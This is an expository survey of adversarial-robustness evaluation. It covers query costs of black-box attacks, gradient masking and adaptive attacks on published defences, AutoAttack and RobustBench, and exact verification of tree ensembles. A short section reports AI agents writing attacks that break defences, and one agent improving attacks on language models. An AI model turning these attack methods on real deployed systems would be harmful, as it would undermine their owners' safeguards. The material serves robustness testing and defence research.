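Transfer was less reliable when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, that used several substitute models and no queries to Clarifai itself. Only 18% of its targeted examples worked.

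### What the queries cost

Two papers from 2018 and 2019 allow a fairly direct comparison of how much work the attacks take. Both report attacks on an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target label for each image, but they used different samples of images.

| Attack | What the tester sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | All scores | 100% | 2,859 |
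| NES | All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| NES, adapted | Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| NES, adapted | Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The NES attack needed over 200 times as many queries with labels alone as with all the scores, though it still usually succeeded. Ilyas and colleagues give Clarifai's price at the time as $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the attack would cost about $28 per image with all the scores and about $6,500 with labels alone. A white-box PGD attack of 100 steps takes about as much computation as 300 queries.

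The tester's goal affects the query count as much as access does. When any wrong label counted as a success, the Square Attack needed a median of only 24 queries on the same kind of network, less than a hundredth of the figure for the targeted attack. A smaller perturbation budget also makes the search harder. On ResNet-50, reducing the budget from 0.05 to 4/255 (about 0.016) raised the average from 73 queries to 652. A query count is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the budget and the goal.

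With enough queries, a black-box attack can match a white-box one. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two adversarially trained MNIST networks with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The best earlier attacks, mostly white-box, had left robust accuracies of 88.13% and 93.33%. The Square Attack left 88.25% and 92.58%, nearly matching the best earlier result on the first network and beating it on the second. But it used up to a million queries per image, even though MNIST images have only 784 pixels.

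### Robust image models

Most of these costs come from undefended networks, which are easy to fool. The 2026 version of *RobustBlack* (2024) tests black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models, using 5,000 images and an L∞ budget of 4/255. These are its success rates for a fairly simple defended network, ResNet-50, and for a much larger and more robust one, Swin-L:

| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
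|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Parameters and scores | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | Up to 1,000 queries with scores | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | Up to 1,000 queries with labels | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten transfer attacks | An undefended substitute | 1.0–2.9% | 0.2–1.1% |

An evaluator who ran only the Square Attack on this ResNet-50 would conclude that it withstood about 84% of attacks, when the true figure is at most 56%. With only the best transfer attack, the estimate would be 97%. The strongest transfer attack succeeded 90% of the time on an undefended ResNet-50, so an attack's success against ordinary networks is a poor guide to its success against robust ones. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, similarly criticizes earlier studies of attacks that use several substitutes for testing them only under overly optimistic conditions.

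Gradients probably don't explain the whole gap. AutoAttack combines three white-box attacks with the Square Attack itself (*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025), and it succeeds on an image if any of the four does. The limit of 1,000 queries is also low, and the Square Attack would presumably find more errors with a higher one. More computation didn't always help much, though. *RobustBlack* also gave two attacks that combine substitutes with queries four times their usual budget against the defended ResNet-50. One rose from 3.6% to 5.2%, and the other stayed below 3%.

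Choosing a better substitute helped more. With adversarially trained substitutes, the success rate of BASES, a combined attack, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L, and that of GHOST, a transfer attack, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against an undefended target, robust substitutes lowered success rates by 35 percentage points on average. The reason seems to be how closely the substitute's gradients match the target's. *RobustBlack* compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets were more like those of robust substitutes than those of undefended ones, even when the architectures were very different. A tester without access to the target therefore has to guess what kind of defence it uses, and even with the best guess, the attacks here found about half as many errors as AutoAttack.

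Models that resist white-box attacks usually resist black-box attacks too, but the rankings can differ. One model in *RobustBlack* combines a robust network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded slightly less often against this model than against Swin-L, but most transfer attacks succeeded about three times as often, though still less than 3% of the time. *RobustBlack* attributes this to the ordinary network, which resembles the substitutes that the attackers used.

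## Why a failed white-box attack proves little

Carlini and colleagues note that robustness to white-box attack implies robustness to black-box attack, but not the other way round. A tester who has the parameters can run the model privately and send it any query that a black-box attacker could send. Every black-box attack is therefore open to the white-box tester too, so the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best black-box one.

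This argument is correct, but evaluators run a specific algorithm such as PGD, not the best possible white-box attack, and that algorithm may do worse than a black-box attack. Suppose PGD finds no error within a budget of 0.03, and the Square Attack then finds one at a distance of 0.02. The implication still holds, because r* was at most 0.02 and the model was never robust within that budget. PGD's failure did not show that the model was robust to white-box attack.

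A model that withstands even the best attacks may still not be robust. In 2017, a defence that cleans images with a denoising network won a competition in which it faced more than 100 black-box attacks. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%.

### A zero gradient near a decision boundary

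Suppose a model's only input is a photograph's average brightness x, between 0 and 1. Its score is x − 0.5, and it returns "day" if the score is positive and "night" otherwise. For a photograph with a brightness of 0.53, r* is 0.03. The developer then adds a step that rounds the score to the nearest hundredth:

score = round(100 · (x − 0.5)) / 100

The rounded score is 0.03 for every brightness between 0.525 and 0.535, so the gradient at 0.53 is zero. It is also zero at almost every other brightness, because the score now changes only in jumps. PGD moves in the direction of the gradient's sign, so a zero gradient leaves it where it started. (A random starting point could land on an error by chance here, but this is much less likely in a photograph with 150,528 numbers.) Yet the label changes to "night" just below 0.505, so r* has fallen to about 0.025, which means rounding has made the model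 slightly less robust even though it completely blocks this attack.

A black-box tester can compare the scores at brightness 0.55 and 0.51, which are 0.05 and 0.01. The estimated slope is 0.04/0.04 = 1, so the tester lowers the brightness and soon finds the error. Comparing brightness 0.531 with 0.529 would have shown no difference in score. The estimate works because it covers a wider region than the gradient, which gives the slope only at a single point.

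In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) give a general version of this example, in which a developer rounds the scores of an undefended network very finely. They add that an attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it and attack the undefended network. Decision trees also have zero gradients almost everywhere, and a later section describes a gradient attack on smoothed trees that did worse than a black-box attack.

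### Three forms of gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has errors but its gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attack. It found that seven relied on gradient masking, which took three forms.

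**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with jumps, like the rounding above. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a brightness of 0.66 with the digits 1111110000, one 1 for each tenth that the brightness exceeds. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA leaves the model unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For the rounding above, it would treat the step as changing nothing, which gives a gradient of 1. The designers' attack had left thermometer encoding with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA left 0% at the same budget.

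**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness. One defence enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. A gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) corrects for this by averaging the gradients from many random draws to search for a change that works for most of them. The designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of sizes and positions and left the model with 32.8% accuracy; they considered a larger attack computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in ten out of ten trials.

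**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence performs a long chain of computations, because backpropagation multiplies the rates of change along the chain. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. PixelDefend, which cleans an image with many runs of a generative model, has this problem. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the cleaning step by searching only among images that the step would leave unchanged, although BPDA was enough for PixelDefend.

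| Defence | Form of masking | Correction | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also stochastic | BPDA, EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Shattered | Errors made with high confidence | 5% |
| Random removal of activations | Stochastic | Gradients averaged over 10 draws | 0% |
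| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |

The rows come from different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Athalye and colleagues count the first six as complete failures and Defense-GAN as a partial one. The other two of the nine defences used forms of adversarial training. The attacks did not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers had claimed, and the better one kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

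Masking can also undermine adversarial training, because a model trained against a weak attack learns to resist only that attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training seemed to reach 80% accuracy under attack, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

### Gradient-free attacks as a check

Uesato and colleagues quantify this problem as a model's "obscurity" to an attack, which is its true error rate within the budget minus the error rate that the attack finds. If the true error rate is 100% but the attack finds errors for only a quarter of the images, the model's obscurity to that attack is 75 percentage points. Researchers usually can't compute the true error rate, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and therefore on the obscurity.

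Their stronger attack was SPSA, a gradient-free method. It resembles the NES attack but moves every pixel up or down at random by the same small amount, then compares the losses. On ImageNet, SPSA reduced the accuracy of the JPEG compression defense from 15%, measured with examples transferred from the undefended network, to 0%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75%, also measured with a transfer attack, to 10%. Athalye and colleagues reached a similar 9% with BPDA, and because the two methods are so different, their agreement is good evidence that PixelDefend offers little protection.

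The same check can support a defence. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy against PGD and 51% against SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. A failed PGD attack is therefore more informative about this network than about one that compresses its images first. It still doesn't prove robustness, because both attacks could miss the same errors. Adversarial training also doesn't always prevent gradient masking. Training against one-step attacks can cause it, and a hundred runs of PGD still greatly overestimated the robustness of the MNIST network, which was also adversarially trained.

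Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before running any attack, whether the evaluation would find adversarial examples if the model had them. The evaluation of the denoising defence would not have. The defence's designers built their "white-box" attacks on the undefended classifier, so there was no particular reason to expect those examples to still work after denoising.

### Warning signs

Some results are impossible if the attacks work properly, so they reveal a faulty attack even when nobody knows the model's true robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for the following:

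| Result | Why it points to a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack finds errors that the white-box attack missed | The white-box tester could have run the same attack, so the gradients are probably masked |
| One step works better than many | An attack with many steps should improve on the first, so it is probably stuck or using a bad step size |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one did, and many more |
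| Accuracy stays above guessing at a huge budget | The attacker can erase the image completely |
| Random noise finds errors that the attack missed | A directed search should do better than blind sampling |
| Doubling the number of steps finds more errors | The attack stopped too early |

Testing with a huge budget shows especially clearly when an attack is failing. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any photograph into the same solid grey image. A deterministic model gives that image only one label, so with ten equally common labels its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence, an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, that reported nearly 40% at this budget. That result showed that the attack was failing, although the defence's designers had presented the graph as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy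 fell quickly as the budget grew. The implementation took logarithms of numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those steps, changed the loss and restarted the attack several times, which reduced accuracy at a normal budget from the reported 57% to below 5%.

Comparing only average success rates can miss signs that a white-box attack is failing. Suppose a white-box attack finds errors for 60 of 100 images and a black-box attack for 50. The white-box attack looks stronger, as expected. But if 25 of the black-box errors are on images that the white-box attack missed, robust accuracy is at most 15%, not 40%, and something is wrong with the gradients on those 25 images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to compare attacks image by image and to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

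The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence than their presence, because attacks that share a flaw can produce results that look consistent. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to a trend of treating five such signs, listed by Athalye and colleagues, as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs don't cover every case of masking, and they focus on defences that inject random noise into the network. Such randomness also disrupts many gradient-free attacks, whose estimates depend on small differences between scores. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their own checklist, and that some of the strongest defences had not.

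### Adaptive attacks

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, using only well-known techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. The original evaluations had failed for several reasons.

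The k-winners-take-all defence was designed to mask its gradients. It kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could switch many activations on or off and make the scores jump. Its designers assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box ones, and used transfer attacks as an extra check. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr's team instead estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random changes, and repeated this for 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

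Other defences had usable gradients, but the attacks on them optimised the wrong objective. One defence had a separate detector for each label. A classifier first chose a label, and that label's detector then accepted or rejected the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, although it needed to satisfy only one. This wasted much of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time and kept the best result, which reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. The defence showed no signs of gradient masking, so tests for masking would probably have missed the problem.

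A third defence produced extreme scores, with the highest near 0 and the others near −200. With gaps this large, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. The standard remedy is to divide all the scores by a large constant, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged, but here it reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The defence classified an image by comparing its internal features with one fixed point for each label, so Tramèr and colleagues wrote a loss that moved the features straight towards a wrong label's point, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

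A non-standard version of a familiar attack can also mislead. The designers of another defence used their own version of PGD, which did not take the gradient's sign. They told Tramèr and colleagues that this was intentional, but their paper had not mentioned it. This version succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with the margin loss. The unusually large gap led Tramèr and colleagues to inspect the code. In this case, the most important access was to the evaluation's source code, which someone with only the weights would not have had.

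Tramèr and colleagues conclude, as an informal theorem, that for any given attack someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. The rounding step in the brightness example stops PGD in this way. They therefore regard a defence's success against existing attacks, including adaptive attacks designed for earlier defences, as only a sanity check. An evaluator has to work out which parts of the new defence matter and design an attack on them.

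The evaluator still has to decide when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues stopped attacking the defence that used separate detectors while it still had some robust accuracy, because the defence and their attack were both simple and they saw no sign of masking. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random restarts also lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. A failed attack backed by these checks is considerably stronger evidence of robustness than a single failed run of PGD, though Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation remains empirical.

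### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence is slow, and results from different evaluators are hard to compare. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It fixes two common faults in PGD. The first is the fixed step size. AutoAttack's version of PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, halves them when progress stalls, and then continues from the best point so far. The second is the cross-entropy loss, which AutoAttack replaces with one that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so extreme scores alone can't mask the gradient.

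The loss made more difference than the step size. Across the 43 models compared, the most effective version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Adjusting the step size lowered this to 54.00%, and also using the new loss lowered it to 48.53%.

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, so a defence that masks gradients could defeat all three. The fourth, the Square Attack, doesn't need them and is included because it fails under different conditions. In the brightness example with a budget of 0.04, it would try the extremes, 0.49 and 0.57, and find the error almost immediately. AutoAttack runs the four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, and gives the Square Attack up to 5,000 queries per image.

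Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the ultimate attack, which seems right. They tested four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, and AutoAttack only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious images.

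*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. Its organisers fixed the datasets and budgets, such as an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and ran AutoAttack on every model themselves. If another attack finds more errors, the leaderboard also lists the lower accuracy. It flags results for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, and the organisers particularly invite adaptive attacks on those models.

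The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input. These exclusions closely match the three forms of gradient masking. They make the rankings more trustworthy, but they also limit them to models that AutoAttack can test well. A defence that falls outside the rules still needs an adaptive evaluation.

In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% with an additional attack, a difference of two images in 10,000. A model published in 2023 reached 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% accuracy on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind. It finds that the gap in accuracy on unmodified images between recent robust models and ordinary ones has narrowed but remains substantial, especially on harder datasets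 such as CIFAR-100.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. They meant tools like AutoAttack, which apply the same procedure to every model. An AI agent can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, which is closer to what human evaluators do.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested agents on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to return changed versions within the budget. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell to less than half of its accuracy on unmodified images. In the first version of the benchmark, the best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked through four stages:

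| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find a useful direction with one-step FGSM | 13 |
| Break the defence with PGD | 11 |

Old or messy code caused many of the failures. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that it did not have. Gradient masking caused other failures. In one case, the agent could not differentiate a step, so it replaced that step with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding errors. When the gradient existed but pointed in an unhelpful direction, the agent never found the right correction.

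Later in 2025, the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published ones. Models have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Agents have also begun to improve the attack algorithms. In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that an agent had improved existing white-box attacks on language models.

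## How a tree model's parameters give exact answers

FGSM and PGD can't attack a decision tree because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, give this as the main reason researchers had paid little attention to attacks on trees. For the same reason, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) used the Square Attack instead to generate altered inputs for adversarial training of random forests and XGBoost models (XGBoost is a widely used program for growing boosted trees).

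A tester who has the parameters can use the tree's thresholds, which are more useful than a gradient because the tree's output can change only there. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing a feature's value without crossing a threshold doesn't change the model's output. An ensemble that compares income with 50 thresholds can therefore distinguish only 51 levels of income.

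The finite-query argument therefore no longer applies, because a tester who knows the thresholds can check one input from each region and be certain about every other input in that region. However, ten features with 50 thresholds each give 51¹⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁷, which is far too many to check one by one.

Knowing a tree model's thresholds also improves ordinary attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested tree ensembles that detect malicious network traffic. One attack used only the model's scores and tried only the highest and lowest allowed value of each feature, so it could miss a narrow region between them. Zaro added a search that reads the thresholds from the model and tries values just below and just above them, up to 24 per feature. This search still changes one feature at a time, so it could miss errors that require changing two together.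 Zaro therefore also ran an exact method from 2016, described below.

### One tree

Suppose a loan model uses two features, income (x₁) and debt (x₂), both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

```
x₁ ≤ 0.50?
├── yes: refuse
└── no:  x₂ ≤ 0.40?
         ├── yes: approve
         └── no:  refuse
```

The tree approves an applicant with x = (0.62, 0.35). To find r*, the tester measures the distance from the applicant to every leaf box:

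| Leaf box | Decision | Change needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.50 | Refuse | Lower x₁ by 0.12 |
| x₁ > 0.50 and x₂ ≤ 0.40 | Approve | None (the applicant is here) |
| x₁ > 0.50 and x₂ > 0.40 | Refuse | Raise x₂ by 0.05 |

The nearest refusing box is 0.05 away, so r* is 0.05. A change of exactly 0.05 takes the debt to 0.40, where the tree still approves, but any larger change flips the decision. Programs handle this by adding a tiny margin. A value equal to the threshold goes left in scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library, but right in XGBoost.

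Sometimes more than one feature has to change. An applicant at (0.45, 0.55) falls in a refusal box and can reach the approval box only by raising x₁ by 0.05 and lowering x₂ by 0.15. The L∞ distance is 0.15, the L2 distance is about 0.158, and the L0 distance is 2. The tester finds the gap for each feature separately and combines the gaps, so the method works for all three distances, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*.

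In the verification paper from which the definition of r* came, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that does this in a single pass through the tree:

1. Start at the top node with a running distance of 0 and a record of infinity.
2. At each node, follow both branches. If a branch requires the input to cross the threshold, compare the gap with the running distance and carry the larger of the two down that branch.
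3. At each leaf with a different label, lower the record to the running distance if that is smaller.
4. After the last leaf, the record is r*.

For the first applicant, the left branch carries a distance of 0.12 to a refusing leaf, so the record becomes 0.12. The right branch carries 0 to the second node, which passes 0 to the approving leaf and 0.05 to the last refusing leaf, and the record falls to 0.05. (The pseudocode in the paper starts the record at 0, which would make every answer 0. It has to start at infinity.)

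The algorithm visits each node once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. It also finds a very narrow leaf, like the one that 101 evenly spaced income queries missed, as easily as a wide one.

### Two trees

Now suppose the model is an ensemble of two trees. The first tree's leaves have the values −2, +1 and −1, in the order of the table above. The second tree gives −0.5 if x₂ is at most 0.30 and +1.5 otherwise, perhaps because applicants with almost no debt have no record of repaying any. The model approves an applicant if the sum is positive. The applicant at (0.62, 0.35) gets +1 from the first tree and +1.5 from the second, for a total of 2.5.

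A quick way to check whether an approval holds within a given budget is to find the lowest-value leaf the applicant could reach in each tree and add up these values. The true score can't fall below this sum, because no change can do worse than reach the lowest of these leaves in every tree. If the sum is positive, no change within the budget can reverse the approval. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this bound.

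For this applicant, the quick check works up to a budget of 0.05. Beyond that, raising the debt above 0.40 reaches the −1 leaf in the first tree, and lowering it to 0.30 or less reaches the −0.5 leaf in the second. These two leaves sum to −1.5, so the check can't certify any larger budget.

However, no applicant can have a debt that is both above 0.40 and at most 0.30. The two worst leaves belong to boxes that don't overlap, so the total of −1.5 is impossible. With a budget of 0.10, the applicant can reach two leaves in each tree, which gives four pairs:

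| First tree | Second tree | Do the boxes overlap? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (x₂ ≤ 0.40) | +1.5 (x₂ > 0.30) | Yes | +2.5 |
| +1 (x₂ ≤ 0.40) | −0.5 (x₂ ≤ 0.30) | Yes | +0.5 |
| −1 (x₂ > 0.40) | +1.5 (x₂ > 0.30) | Yes | +0.5 |
| −1 (x₂ > 0.40) | −0.5 (x₂ ≤ 0.30) | No | Impossible |

With a budget of 0.10, all the possible totals are positive, so the approval is safe. At 0.12, the income can fall to 0.50, which reaches the first tree's −2 leaf. Adding the second tree's +1.5 gives a total of −0.5, which means a refusal. So r* is exactly 0.12, more than twice what the quick check certified. The second tree makes this decision more robust, which examining the trees separately would not show.

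A fast exact method exists for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single threshold. Each stump depends on only one feature, and an L∞ budget lets every feature move by the full amount regardless of the others. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore group the stumps by feature, sort the thresholds, find the worst value for each feature, and add up the results. For T stumps, this takes time proportional to T log T.

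The method depends on the choice of distance. Under an L1 or L2 budget, moving one feature leaves less for the others, so an attacker has to choose which thresholds to cross. Wang and colleagues show that this can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. No known fast method always solves that problem exactly.

### Why some ensembles are hard to check

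*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proves that finding an adversarial example for an ensemble of full trees is NP-complete, even under an L∞ budget. A program can check a proposed answer quickly, but a fast method for finding answers in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT instance is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition has three parts, at least one of which must hold. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies the whole list.

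Kantchelian and colleagues make one feature for each variable, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and one small tree for each condition. The condition above becomes:

```
A > 0.5?
├── yes: +1
└── no:  B > 0.5?
         ├── no:  +1
         └── yes: C > 0.5?
                  ├── yes: +1
                  └── no:  −m
```

The model has one tree for each of the puzzle's m conditions. In each tree, only one path violates the condition, and it ends in a leaf worth −m. Every other leaf is worth +1. An input that satisfies every condition therefore scores m, while an input that violates at least one scores at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. So the model gives a positive score to some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

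Each tree here has only four leaves, and the tester can read all of them, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the trees share features. The proof also doesn't involve distance. For some ensembles, it is hard to find any input that gets the other label, let alone the nearest one.

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study what makes an ensemble hard to analyse. They ask how few features have to change to flip a decision, which is r* for the L0 distance. A program can always answer this quickly for a single tree. For ensembles, the problem is NP-complete even if every tree has a small fixed size. If the number of trees is fixed instead, the running time is polynomial in the tree size, although the exponent probably has to rise with the number of trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when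 the model will need to be analysed.

Kantchelian and colleagues suggest that the ensembles ordinary training produces may be much easier to check than the worst case. Ordinary training isn't designed to encode puzzles, so worst-case hardness doesn't show that trained ensembles are hard to check in practice.

### The integer program

The exact method expresses the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which a solver minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. The method can use commercial solvers without modification, and these have improved over decades of use in areas such as scheduling.

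For the two-tree loan model, three variables record the answer to each threshold question. The variable p is 1 if x₁ ≤ 0.50 and 0 otherwise, q is 1 if x₂ ≤ 0.30, and s is 1 if x₂ ≤ 0.40. Five more variables show which leaf is active: a, b and c for the first tree's leaves (−2, +1 and −1), and d and e for the second tree's (−0.5 and +1.5). The last variable, t, is the size of the change. The solver minimises t subject to:

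```
q ≤ s                               thresholds in order
a + b + c = 1     d + e = 1         one leaf per tree
a = p   b ≤ s ≤ 1 − c   d = q       leaves match the answers
−2a + b − c − 0.5d + 1.5e ≤ 0       the model refuses
0.12p ≤ t                           change in x₁
0.05q + 0.05(1 − s) ≤ t             change in x₂
```

The first constraint prevents q from being 1 while s is 0, because a debt of at most 0.30 is also at most 0.40. This excludes the impossible pair of leaves, since choosing the first tree's −1 leaf (c = 1) forces s to be 0 and choosing the second tree's −0.5 leaf (d = 1) forces q to be 1.

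The last two lines measure the distance from this applicant. Lowering the income to 0.50 is a change of 0.12. Moving the debt out of the interval between 0.30 and 0.40 takes a change of 0.05 in either direction. Because t has to be at least as large as both changes, it is the L∞ distance. For the L1 distance, the solver would minimise the sum of the changes, and for L0 it would minimise the number of features that change.

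A solver usually begins by letting p, q and s take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. Here the minimum is then about 0.038. This is a valid lower bound on r*, because allowing fractions only adds possibilities, but it is worse than the 0.05 from the quick check. The solver then picks a fractional variable and tries both of its whole values:

- With p = 0, the income stays above 0.50, and no values of the other variables make the model refuse, even with fractions.
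- With p = 1, the smallest t is 0.12, and all the variables are whole numbers.

The search ends with r* = 0.12, because the solver has found a failing input at that distance and proved that none is closer. This procedure is called branch and bound. On a large ensemble, the solver may have to split on many variables, and each split can double the number of cases. The size of the program grows only in proportion to the model, but the time needed to solve it can grow exponentially.

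Testers can also add constraints to exclude inputs that could never occur. Suppose three features record whether an applicant is employed, self-employed or retired, and exactly one of them must be 1. A single equation ensures this. Without it, the solver might report a failure that depends on an applicant who is all three at once.

The same calculation can find the smallest change to a refused loan application that would make the model approve it. Researchers call the changed application a counterfactual explanation. Khouna and colleagues compare several exact methods for finding one under constraints, such as holding fixed any feature the applicant can't change. Their own method replaces the yes-or-no variables for each numerical feature with one whole number for the interval between thresholds that contains the feature's value. It performed best overall across ten datasets. The integer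 program remained competitive when the features had a moderate number of thresholds, and a method based on logic solvers did especially well on forests in which every tree casts one vote.

### Overlapping boxes as a graph

Chen and colleagues turn the problem into one about graphs, networks of points joined by lines. They draw a point for every leaf whose box the input can reach within a given budget, and join two points if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so lines only join points from different trees.

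A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. With K trees, a clique of K points contains one leaf from each tree and corresponds to a combination of leaves that some input within the budget reaches. The tester adds up the leaf values in each of these cliques. If no total changes the decision, the model is robust within that budget. The table above for the budget of 0.10 lists three cliques and one pair that isn't joined.

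To find r*, the tester repeats the check with different budgets, halving the range of possible values each time. Ten checks shrink the range by a factor of 1,024.

Checking pairs is enough because leaf boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so if every two boxes overlap, all of them share a common region. Other shapes can lack this property. For example, three long, thin bars can form a triangle in which every two bars cross but no point lies on all three. Suppose three leaf boxes have income intervals of above 0.1 and up to 0.5, above 0.3 and up to 0.8, and above 0.4 and up to 0.9. The largest lower end is 0.4. The other two intervals overlap the one that starts there, so they must extend beyond 0.4. All three therefore contain the values above 0.4 and up to 0.5, the smallest upper end.

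The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. A box is one interval for each feature, so the tester can apply this reasoning to each feature separately. If every pair of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a region, which is also a box.

This argument works for an L∞ budget because the inputs it allows also form a box, but it doesn't work for other budgets. Suppose an input at (0, 0) may change by a total of 1 under the L1 distance. It can reach either the box x₁ > 0.6 or the box x₂ > 0.6, and the boxes overlap, but reaching both at once takes a total change of more than 1.2. Wang and colleagues fix this by finding the region that all the boxes share and then measuring its distance from the input.

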